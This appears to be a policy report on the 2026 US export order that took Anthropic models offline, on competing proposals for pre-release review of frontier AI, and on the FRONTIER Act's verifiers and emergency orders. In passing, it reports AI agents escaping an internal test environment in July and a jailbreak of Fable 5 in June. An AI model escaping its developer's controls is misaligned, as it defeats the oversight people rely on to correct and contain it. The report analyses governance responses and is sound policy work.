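Anthropic said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Most of them probably lost little, because they had been able to use it for less than four days and the company's other models remained available throughout. Legion's claim that it depended on Fable 5 is a little surprising for the same reasons, although a start-up can rebuild a product around a new model very quickly.

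Cyber defenders had more to lose. The NSA had reportedly pushed for controls, but it was using the latest Mythos and was affected by the order, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*. More than 80 security executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Nextgov that the controls restricted only organisations that needed to test their own systems. Criminals could use other models, and Chinese open-weight ones were beginning to show similar abilities.

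Foreign governments concluded they shouldn't rely on American AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight", as quoted in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The order also undercut President Trump's own programme, begun in July 2025, to sell packages of American AI to allies.

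All of this is testimony, mostly from people who opposed the order, and nobody has quantified the losses. The benefits are just as hard to measure. The government hasn't pointed to an attack that the shutdown prevented, though one would leave little evidence.

### The danger of political abuse

A common objection to recall powers is that officials will use them against companies they dislike. In June 2026 the administration had a grudge against Anthropic. Earlier that year, the company had refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by naming it a "supply-chain risk", a label it had never before applied to an American business. A federal judge blocked parts of that decision in March, and the government appealed. Two days after the export order, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated having "kicked Anthropic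 out of our building—forever" (Fortune, 2026). The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable abilities.

Other evidence makes it less likely that the order was meant to punish Anthropic. Amazon, which raised the alarm, had invested at least $13 billion in the company and had no obvious reason to want it ruined. Officials asked for a voluntary withdrawal before issuing the order. One official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any that did would also have to go through the government. Two weeks later OpenAI, whose chief executive was on much better terms with Trump, held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Trump said on 19 June that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

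Most likely, officials who already distrusted Anthropic overreacted to a real worry. But outsiders can't be sure, because the government published neither its evidence nor its criteria. The same secrecy would protect an official who used such an order to retaliate against a company.

The order may also give the government leverage that outlasts it. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary testing scheme that Trump set up on 2 June. Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has since said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that doesn't "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Cato fears that a future administration could use the same power to punish a developer whose model it considers "too woke". Center for American Progress'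 *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) raises a similar concern from the opposite side of politics. It describes a scenario in which officials secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats.

Legion went to court, and Anthropic won an injunction against the Pentagon. Cato therefore goes too far when it argues that a company cannot challenge such a decision in court because the government need not publish its reasons. Secrecy does make a challenge slower and harder, though, and a company that needs officials' goodwill may prefer to negotiate.

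Many of the order's critics still want the government to have some power of this kind. The Center for American Progress says the president may need a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Anthropic wrote on the night of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Two days before the order, Amodei had proposed basing such decisions on outside assessments, with protection against political favouritism. Rozenshtein thinks Congress must set standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch models on and off.

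Opponents of licensing draw a different lesson. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* argues that unexplained export orders are even worse than a regulator that approves models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. But it also raises the suspicion that Anthropic will use the episode to get the licensing regime the company has long wanted. That suspicion may be justified, since rules acceptable to Anthropic might be harder on its competitors, but it doesn't answer the argument that officials are already exercising the power without any rules.

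A new statute would protect companies only if officials could not bypass it. If Congress created a careful procedure for recalling models but left export law as it is, an official with weak evidence would send another letter. The Center for American Progress therefore wants its safeguards to apply whichever law the government invokes. Any review would also have to be fast. Legion took 11 days to file its complaint and the controls ended a week later, so a court that needed months would have ruled too late to help.

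The June order showed that the government will act without a recall power. The risk of abuse, usually an argument against giving officials that power, is therefore now also a reason to define it narrowly in a statute. Opponents of a statute need the courts to rule that export law doesn't cover the use of a hosted model. Legion's case ended before a judge could decide that.

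## Proposals for government approval before release

No American law requires a developer to get government approval before releasing a model. In the summer of 2026, however, OpenAI kept a finished model from the public until the government agreed to its release. Several companies and campaign groups want to put such reviews into law, and they disagree most about whether the reviewer should be able to block a release.

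### American practice since June

On May 21, President Trump called off the signing of an order on early government access to AI models because he didn't want to endanger America's lead in AI, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026).

The president signed a revised version on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and officials choose together. The public may wait longer.

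The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This prevents officials from citing that section as the source of such a power, but it doesn't ban licensing, and agencies keep whatever authority they have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to force two Anthropic models offline. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer can't sue over a breach of it.

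The first model to go through something like this process was OpenAI's GPT-5.6. In late June the White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the launch to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American company before a launch. About 20 companies got a preview on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved their participation, but OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" their participation with the government.

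CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the model while OpenAI's staff met officials. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration cleared it on 7 July. OpenAI released it to the public two days later, 13 days after the preview began. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). It is unclear from Altman's phrase whether the changes were to the model, its safeguards or the launch plan, so it is weak evidence that the review made anyone safer.

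Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's, which is legally correct. But OpenAI also objected to making this kind of process the long-term default, because it "keeps the best tools from users".

In early August officials finished the framework that the June order called for. They showed it to the companies taking part but don't plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The order classified the testing process but not the framework. A White House official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Fortune (2026) reported that smaller developers were unhappy because they could not see which models the framework covers or who gets early access.

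People briefed on the framework said it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art". It leaves out open models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This gap is odd from a safety point of view, since regulators can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

In the autumn the White House added to the voluntary system. Technology executives agreed to an accord under which "independent auditors" will help assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force reports to Trump and the White House chief of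 staff, Susie Wiles, and is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and the public (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*), but this role doesn't include a right to refuse a release. In early December 2026, a developer could still lawfully release a model without asking permission, although it risked another export order if officials objected.

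### An aviation regulator for AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a stronger system in *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June. He compares frontier models to aeroplanes and wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would have to test each model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it.

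The detailed framework that Anthropic (2026) published with the essay is less strict than the comparison with aviation suggests. A regulator must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, but Anthropic's framework doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Developers publish their test results when they release a significantly more capable model. At least every six months, they also publish a wider risk report, which an independent evaluator then reviews. The framework doesn't say how long a review should take.

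An agency could intervene only if the developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found that the models in use posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict models already in use.

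Anthropic presents these powers as options and adds possible limits on them. One would forbid the agency to act on its own assessment of risk. Another would require it to go to court for every remedy, with temporary measures allowed if a catastrophe was imminent. Under both limits, officials could not have taken Fable 5 offline on the basis of a phone call from Amazon. They also could not act on secret intelligence about a danger that the evaluator had missed, which is a serious drawback of protecting against arbitrary orders in this way.

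### A standards body on the model of FINRA

In a July essay, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a different institution, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). The brokerage industry pays for FINRA, which oversees brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain. A contributor to Lawfare had suggested the idea in April, and Google had adopted a version of it in June. Days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, which Wiles was reviewing.

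In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes a new body that would have independent experts and open-source representatives on its board and get most of its money from industry. It would set benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as frontier, whether open or closed, American or foreign. Developers would share such models up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception, and would update the tests perhaps every three months.

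Sharing would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The scheme would then amount to full prior approval, unlike Anthropic's framework. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or where a developer that failed could appeal. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if it judged one necessary. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year, which now looks very unlikely.

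### A compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) asks Congress to make testing compulsory but leaves the decision to release with the developer. CAISI would examine the most capable models and their safeguards before public release and recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it responded. Congress would set a deadline for the test, and if CAISI missed it for lack of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

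In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary with the same title as OpenAI's paper, Khan (2026) points out that the requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. A Congress that didn't want to restrain developers could cut the agency's budget without changing the law.

OpenAI proposes one indirect penalty, which is to bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. This would give developers that want government customers a reason to cooperate. Read literally, though, the rule requires only that an evaluation take place, so a system that did badly could still qualify.

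### Examiners and licences

In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan that relies on continuous supervision. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least $10^{26}$ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards for these developers' safety frameworks, and its examiners would test models and inspect safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest banks. The rules would also cover models that a developer uses only internally. Private verifiers could later take over part of the work, but only where the government had certified that enough competent ones existed.

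Under ARI's plan, no model needs routine clearance. But during a dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate, further development or deployment should stop, and ARI sets no time limit for resolving the dispute. An examiner who doubted a safeguard could therefore hold up a release until the dispute ended. By contrast, emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court for an extension. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

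The strictest scheme comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against what it considers a risk of human extinction from AI. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one before it trained a model with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and anyone building an application on a licensed model would need another, which would be automatic if the application added no significant abilities. The third would apply to data centres capable of more than $10^{17}$ operations per second. At that speed a data centre would take

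$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{17}} = 10^{8}\text{ seconds},$$

or about three years, to reach the threshold for a training licence, so the scheme would cover many sites that are far too small to train a frontier model on their own.

ControlAI would also ban some AI abilities outright, and the regulator could revoke licences, delete systems and pursire criminal charges against developers that broke the bans. One ban would forbid AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems. Developers already use AI this way. Transformer's *Going in blind* reported that in February OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as instrumental in creating itself. If enforced as written, the ban would stop much current research as well as the distant dangers ControlAI has in mind.

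ControlAI's more recent work focuses on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in general. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit developing superintelligence in Britain and restrict the steps that lead to it. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

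| Proposal | Who tests | How long | Standard | Who can refuse a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Federal government | Up to 30 days | Classified cyber threshold for coverage; no pass mark | Nobody |
| Anthropic | Independent evaluator, perhaps an agency later | Not set | No significant risk of catastrophe in four areas | An agency or a court, after a listed failure |
| Hassabis | Industry-funded body with federal laboratories | Up to 30 days | A pass in regularly updated tests | The body, once a pass is compulsory |
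| OpenAI | CAISI | A deadline set by Congress | Findings and advice, with no pass mark | Nobody |
| ARI | Government examiners | Continuous | Federal minimum standards | The government, in a dispute over safeguards or by emergency order |
| ControlAI | National regulator | Not set | Licence conditions and banned abilities | The regulator |

### When approval is worth the wait

A simple calculation helps to show what these people disagree about. Suppose a developer is about to release a model. Let $d$ be the chance that it is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, $c$ the chance that a review would catch the danger and stop the release, and $H$ the harm this would avoid. If the model is safe, the review only delays it, for $D$ days at a cost of $k$ per day. Approval is worthwhile when

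$$d \times c \times H > (1-d) \times D \times k.$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a review catches half of the dangerous models. The review delays each release by 30 days at $5 million a day, which comes to $150 million. If one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the review avoids $0.001 \times 0.5 \times \$100\text{ billion} = \$50$ million of harm on average, so it costs more than it saves. If one in 100 is dangerous, it avoids $500 million, well over the cost of the delay. The review breaks even when about one model in 330 is dangerous.

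Changing one assumption at a time moves that balance point:

| Change | Share of dangerous models at which approval pays |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| The review takes 13 days, as the GPT-5.6 preview did | 0.13% |
| The review catches only one dangerous model in ten | 1.5% |
| Shutting the model down after release would avoid 90% of the harm anyway | 3% |
| The catastrophe costs $1 trillion | 0.03% |

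The result depends mainly on the chance that a model is dangerous, because people's estimates of it differ so much. Someone who thinks it is one in 100,000 should reject an approval requirement in every row of the table, and someone who thinks it is one in 20 should accept one in every row. The length of the review matters less, although much of the argument is about it, since cutting the review from 30 days to 13 only roughly halves the balance point. The chance of danger is also the hardest number to measure, because no released model has yet caused a catastrophe on this scale. Estimates of it should count only dangers that the developer's own tests would have missed or that the developer would have ignored.

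The fourth row is important for open models. Prior approval adds less for a hosted model if officials can have it shut down quickly, which would prevent much of the harm. They can't do this with open weights after release, so approval becomes worthwhile at 0.3% instead of 3%. On these numbers, a government with limited staff should review open models first, but the August framework leaves them out.

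The designers of a review have the most influence over $c$, which they can raise with better tests and a power to refuse approval. Under OpenAI's plan, a test that found a serious danger would prevent harm only if the developer then held the model back. Many developers probably would, since they would have to publish the finding, but the company most likely to ignore it is also the one for which the review matters most.

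### The case against, and the replies

The most immediate objection to requiring approval is that it delays release. If a model helps people find and fix software flaws, a month's wait also leaves defenders without a useful tool. But the June order lets selected defenders use such a model first, which can give them a head start on attackers. Delay also does less harm than the model's total value would suggest, because customers still have the previous version and official tests can run during the weeks of testing that developers do anyway.

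A queue would be more worrying. One model waited thirteen days even with the full attention of the White House, and a busy agency might take much longer over its tenth model of the year. OpenAI's deadline avoids long waits by allowing the release of untested models. If the agency had to approve every model, a lack of staff would delay safe ones. Congress can't avoid this tradeoff by wording the law more carefully, but it can reduce it by paying for enough testers.

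Critics also suspect that large developers want rules that small rivals can't afford. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's plan would renew this accusation, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the plan as partly a way to strengthen Anthropic's position in the industry. The usual reply is that small companies would be exempt. Anthropic's rules would apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending, and Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier.

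That answers the objection for most start-ups, but not for one that is about to catch up with the leaders. Khan calls the audits and tests in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" at that point. Hassabis's benchmarks could have the same effect, since a small laboratory that built an excellent model cheaply would have to pass them like everyone else. It should have to pass them if the model is dangerous, but the government could pay for the test, so that it delayed the start-up without costing it money it didn't have.

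Industry influence over the tests is harder to deal with. Hassabis would begin with tests developed in consultation with the leading laboratories and paid for mostly by industry, and OpenAI wants CAISI to work out some of its methods with developers. Involving developers is practical because they employ most of the people who understand these models. Khan thinks the government could run the assessments itself while there are only about five frontier developers, and that this might be faster and more independent. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are wary of any new regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies, and prefer to start with measures such as better government access to information.

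A more serious problem is that the tests are weak. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the model had done so well on all of the company's cyber tests that the tests could no longer track its progress. Anthropic resorted to surveying 16 employees to judge whether the model could automate a junior researcher's work. OpenAI said the same week that it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the company's "High" threshold for cyber risk. Khan adds that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development.

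Supporters of approval reply that the tests will improve only if someone funds and uses them, which is why Hassabis would start with a voluntary period and OpenAI would wait until CAISI was ready. This is sensible, but neither plan would stop a dangerous model in the meantime. ARI's examiners could be useful sooner, since they can check whether a company followed its own safety rules even when nobody can measure the model's abilities precisely.

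Poor tests also make the burden of proof very important. ControlAI would forbid any model whose developer lacks a robust argument that it won't use its dangerous abilities, so an inconclusive test would count against release. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could act on the danger itself only after finding significant risk, so the same test result would allow release. Developers now often write that they "cannot rule out" a danger, so this difference could decide many cases.

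Finally, opponents warn that foreign developers will gain if American ones have to wait for approval. The worry became more pressing in July, when the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, which "shocks the world" according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*. Hassabis would address this by requiring foreign frontier models to pass the same tests before deployment in the United States. That would protect American companies at home, but their rivals could still sell untested models elsewhere.

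The harm to American developers depends on which work has to wait for approval. A review just before release would delay sales by a few weeks, but researchers could keep using the model and training the next one, so the country's technical lead should shrink very little. ControlAI's training licence would stop the research itself until a regulator agreed, and ARI's halts could also apply to development. Those plans would set American developers back much more if China didn't adopt similar rules, so ControlAI treats a national ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

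## The FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI developers to hire independent, government-licensed verifiers. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law as a makeshift basis for such a power. The bill would grant the power explicitly, with time limits and a duty to give reasons.

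### From draft to bill

The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. Under the draft, CAISI would have licensed the verifiers, and the duties on frontier developers would have expired after three years (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would also have barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models during those three years.

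The limit on the states drew most of the criticism. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

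Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft so that each part could go to the committee responsible for its subject, and the frontier rules became the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on 23 July with two co-sponsors from each party. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, as quoted in Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

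In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a combined AI package could reach a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since begun to rework the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes, according to a Politico story cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. A new version would probably keep much of the July text.

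### Who is covered

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Each tier has its own duties and those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
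| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessments |

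King supports the bill but points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue and still stay in the lowest tier, with no framework or audit. King would apply the top tier to companies that pass either test. The department may raise the computing threshold but not lower it, which would be a mistake if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computation.

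The incident rule is broader than California's because it covers any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July escape of its agents, although the bill doesn't define "loss of control". As in California, the deadline starts only when the developer learns of the incident.

The strongest powers depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

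- helped someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, in a way that is "not publicly available"
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The phrase "not publicly available" could restart the argument over whether the June jailbreak gave attackers anything that other models didn't. The bill excludes information that people can get from a source "other than a foundation model", so a developer could not qualify for that exclusion by pointing to a rival's chatbot. But the developer could still argue that help from a free chatbot is publicly available in the ordinary sense.

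### How an assessment works

A large developer's auditor checks whether the company followed its own safety framework. A very large developer's verifier must also judge whether the framework and the company's safety practices are good enough. King compares the two tasks to marking an essay, where you can see at a glance whether the student answered the question, but judging the argument takes real work.

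The verifier can demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems, as far as the assessment reasonably requires. The developer may impose narrow security rules, and the verifier must describe any serious limits on its access in its report. OpenAI's outside assessors, by contrast, must accept whatever access the company grants. Under the bill, a developer that refuses a verifier could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

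The verifier decides how often to report, but must report at least every six months. It must also send a supplemental report if new information undermines an earlier one.

| Step | Regular report | Supplemental report |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier reports to the department and the developer | At least every six months | Within 7 days of deciding that an earlier finding no longer holds |
| Developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do | Within 14 days | Within 7 days |
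| Verifier gives an opinion on whether that is adequate | Within 7 more days | Within 7 more days |
| Developer sends the department its response and the opinion | By day 30 | By day 21 |

By day 30 of a regular assessment, the developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the verifier's report. If officials think the developer has redacted too much, the department can examine the original and decide whether the bill permits the redaction.

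The bill sets a penalty for missing these deadlines or misrepresenting the response, but none for ignoring the verifier's recommendations. A developer could receive a damning opinion, forward it to the department on time and change nothing. The department might be able to close this gap through its regulations, which must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". But that phrase appears among the rules for licensing verifiers, and the penalty clause doesn't mention it.

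The penalty clause also seems to contain a drafting error. It leaves out the duties to keep records and to show officials the material behind a report, but includes a subsection on state attorneys general that imposes no duties on developers. A court could still order a developer to comply with the omitted duties.

The department could demand an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident, or to check a finding or whether a developer has made the recommended changes. But its officials would have no right to enter a laboratory or test a model themselves, so they would depend on the verifier. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand access to a model for its own staff.

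If a verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary doesn't have to act on the referral. Developers in the lower tiers have no verifier, so officials would need to learn of a danger there from an incident report, an audit or an informant.

### Choosing and licensing the verifiers

King traces the idea of private regulators that compete under a government licence to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The idea's main attraction is flexibility, because Congress sets the goal and verifiers can change their tests as models change, without waiting for a new law. Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted independent verification in several states, supports the bill largely for this reason.

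Competition could also make verifiers lenient, because each developer chooses its own verifier. King expects developers to avoid verifiers with a reputation for being slow or incompetent. They may also avoid those with a reputation for finding problems. Economists have studied this difficulty in field trials of pollution auditors.

Under the bill, the department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier approved turned out to fall short of the safety standard, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This gives verifiers a good reason to record problems. The rule works less well for dangers that nobody discovers until there is a catastrophe. A department with only two or three licensed verifiers would also find it hard to dismiss one. Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the verifiers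 were still independent of the industry.

### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

The verifier must judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. Under the bill, the level is acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. If $B$ is the expected benefit, $p$ the chance of a catastrophe and $H$ the harm it would do, a model passes when

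$$B > p \times H.$$

Read literally, the standard lets a very useful model remain much more dangerous than it needs to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model will bring $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $10 billion, so the model passes easily. A $100 million safeguard that cut the chance to 0.1% would avoid $9 billion in expected harm, but the model passes without it.

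The standard also ignores alternatives. If the developer's previous model already provides $45 billion of the $50 billion in benefits at almost no risk, the new model would still pass, even though it adds only $5 billion in benefits for $10 billion in expected harm.

The Toxic Substances Control Act, an older American law that governs chemicals, dealt with both problems better by using a test of "unreasonable risk". The legislative history quoted in Legal Planet's *The Unreasonable Risk of TSCA Reform* (2015) describes this as weighing the harm against the benefits society would lose from a proposed regulation, taking available substitutes into account. Regulators following that approach would ask whether a particular safeguard was worth having and whether people could use something safer.

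Legal Planet also notes that most people accept more risk from a substance that serves an important purpose, which is a reason to consider benefits at all. A standard of no catastrophic risk would probably rule out every frontier model, or lead verifiers to claim a certainty they don't have. The department could improve the bill's standard without a new law, since it must set minimum requirements for assessments. It could require verifiers to look for cheap safeguards that a developer hasn't adopted, and to count only the benefits that a safer model can't provide.

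Neither change would make the numbers easier to find. A model's benefits can be as hard to estimate as its dangers because they may depend on uses that customers haven't invented yet. Two honest verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions, and a developer could choose the more optimistic verifier.

ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that developers would still weigh the costs and benefits themselves and decide whether to release a dangerous model. This is right about release, since no developer would need a verifier's approval first. The objection applies less to the assessments, because a very large developer would have to defend its judgement to a verifier with full access. But a verifier that reports twice a year may not examine a new model until millions of people are using it.

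Fathom's main request is that the government be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, when an assessment goes badly, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Under the current bill, if a verifier found that a model's risks exceed its benefits, officials could do little except order another assessment unless they also considered the risk imminent. Letting officials enforce the verifier's recommendations, with a right of appeal for the developer, would fill most of this gap without requiring approval for every release.

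### What an emergency order can stop

Section 8 of the bill lets the Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model. The section applies to all frontier developers, including those too small to need a verifier. The Secretary could halt a training run or an experiment inside a laboratory. That power would have mattered in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test.

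An order can apply to particular users, purposes or means of access, or allow a model to run only with certain safeguards. In June, such an order could have required Anthropic to block the technique in Amazon's report while leaving Fable 5 online for everyone.

The Secretary must find that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so on a literal reading the Secretary could act against any model with a foreseeable and material chance of causing a catastrophe. A developer would answer that "imminent" must add a further requirement. Congress should settle in the definition whether the power is for emergencies only or for dangerous models in general.

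The finding must be in writing and give the facts and main reasons. If the department has published methods for judging such a risk, the Secretary must attach a technical assessment that applies them. A department that never publishes methods would avoid this duty. The Secretary must also consult a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but may overrule that official.

### How long an order lasts

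The Secretary can issue a provisional order before making the full finding. The Secretary must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the Secretary decides that the danger is too imminent to wait and explains why in writing. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so the 90 minutes that officials gave Anthropic in June might have been enough.

| Order | What the Secretary needs | How long it lasts | Who can review it |
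|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional | A preliminary determination | Up to 45 days | A hearing officer in the department |
| Final | A written finding, after any hearing | 90 days | The federal district court in Washington |
| Renewed | A new finding based on current facts | Up to 90 days each time, with no limit on renewals | The same court |

A developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the department has 30 days from the request to decide. The department must show its evidence and prove that the evidence is adequate. If the developer asked on day 10 and the department took all 30 days, the Secretary would have five days after the decision to issue a final order before the provisional one expired, and couldn't issue another provisional order on the same facts.

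Every order must state the conditions for ending it, including any steps the developer could take to remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those conditions or the imminent risk has passed. The developer can apply to have the order lifted at any time and must get an answer within 14 days, an assurance Anthropic did not have in June.

Court review is the weakest part of the design. Until there is a final order, courts may review a provisional order only to hear a claim that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. If the Secretary lets a provisional order expire or withdraws it early, a court may never decide whether it was justified. The June order lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have had the same effect without a judge examining the evidence. The Secretary also wouldn't have to publish a provisional order, although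 four congressional committees would get a copy within three days.

Once an order is final, the court must set a schedule within 10 days of a lawsuit challenging it. The court can overturn an arbitrary order, but the order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. A better rule would let a judge briefly review the evidence for a provisional order within the first week or two. That would hardly slow an emergency shutdown, since the model would already be offline.

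### Copies, penalties and other laws

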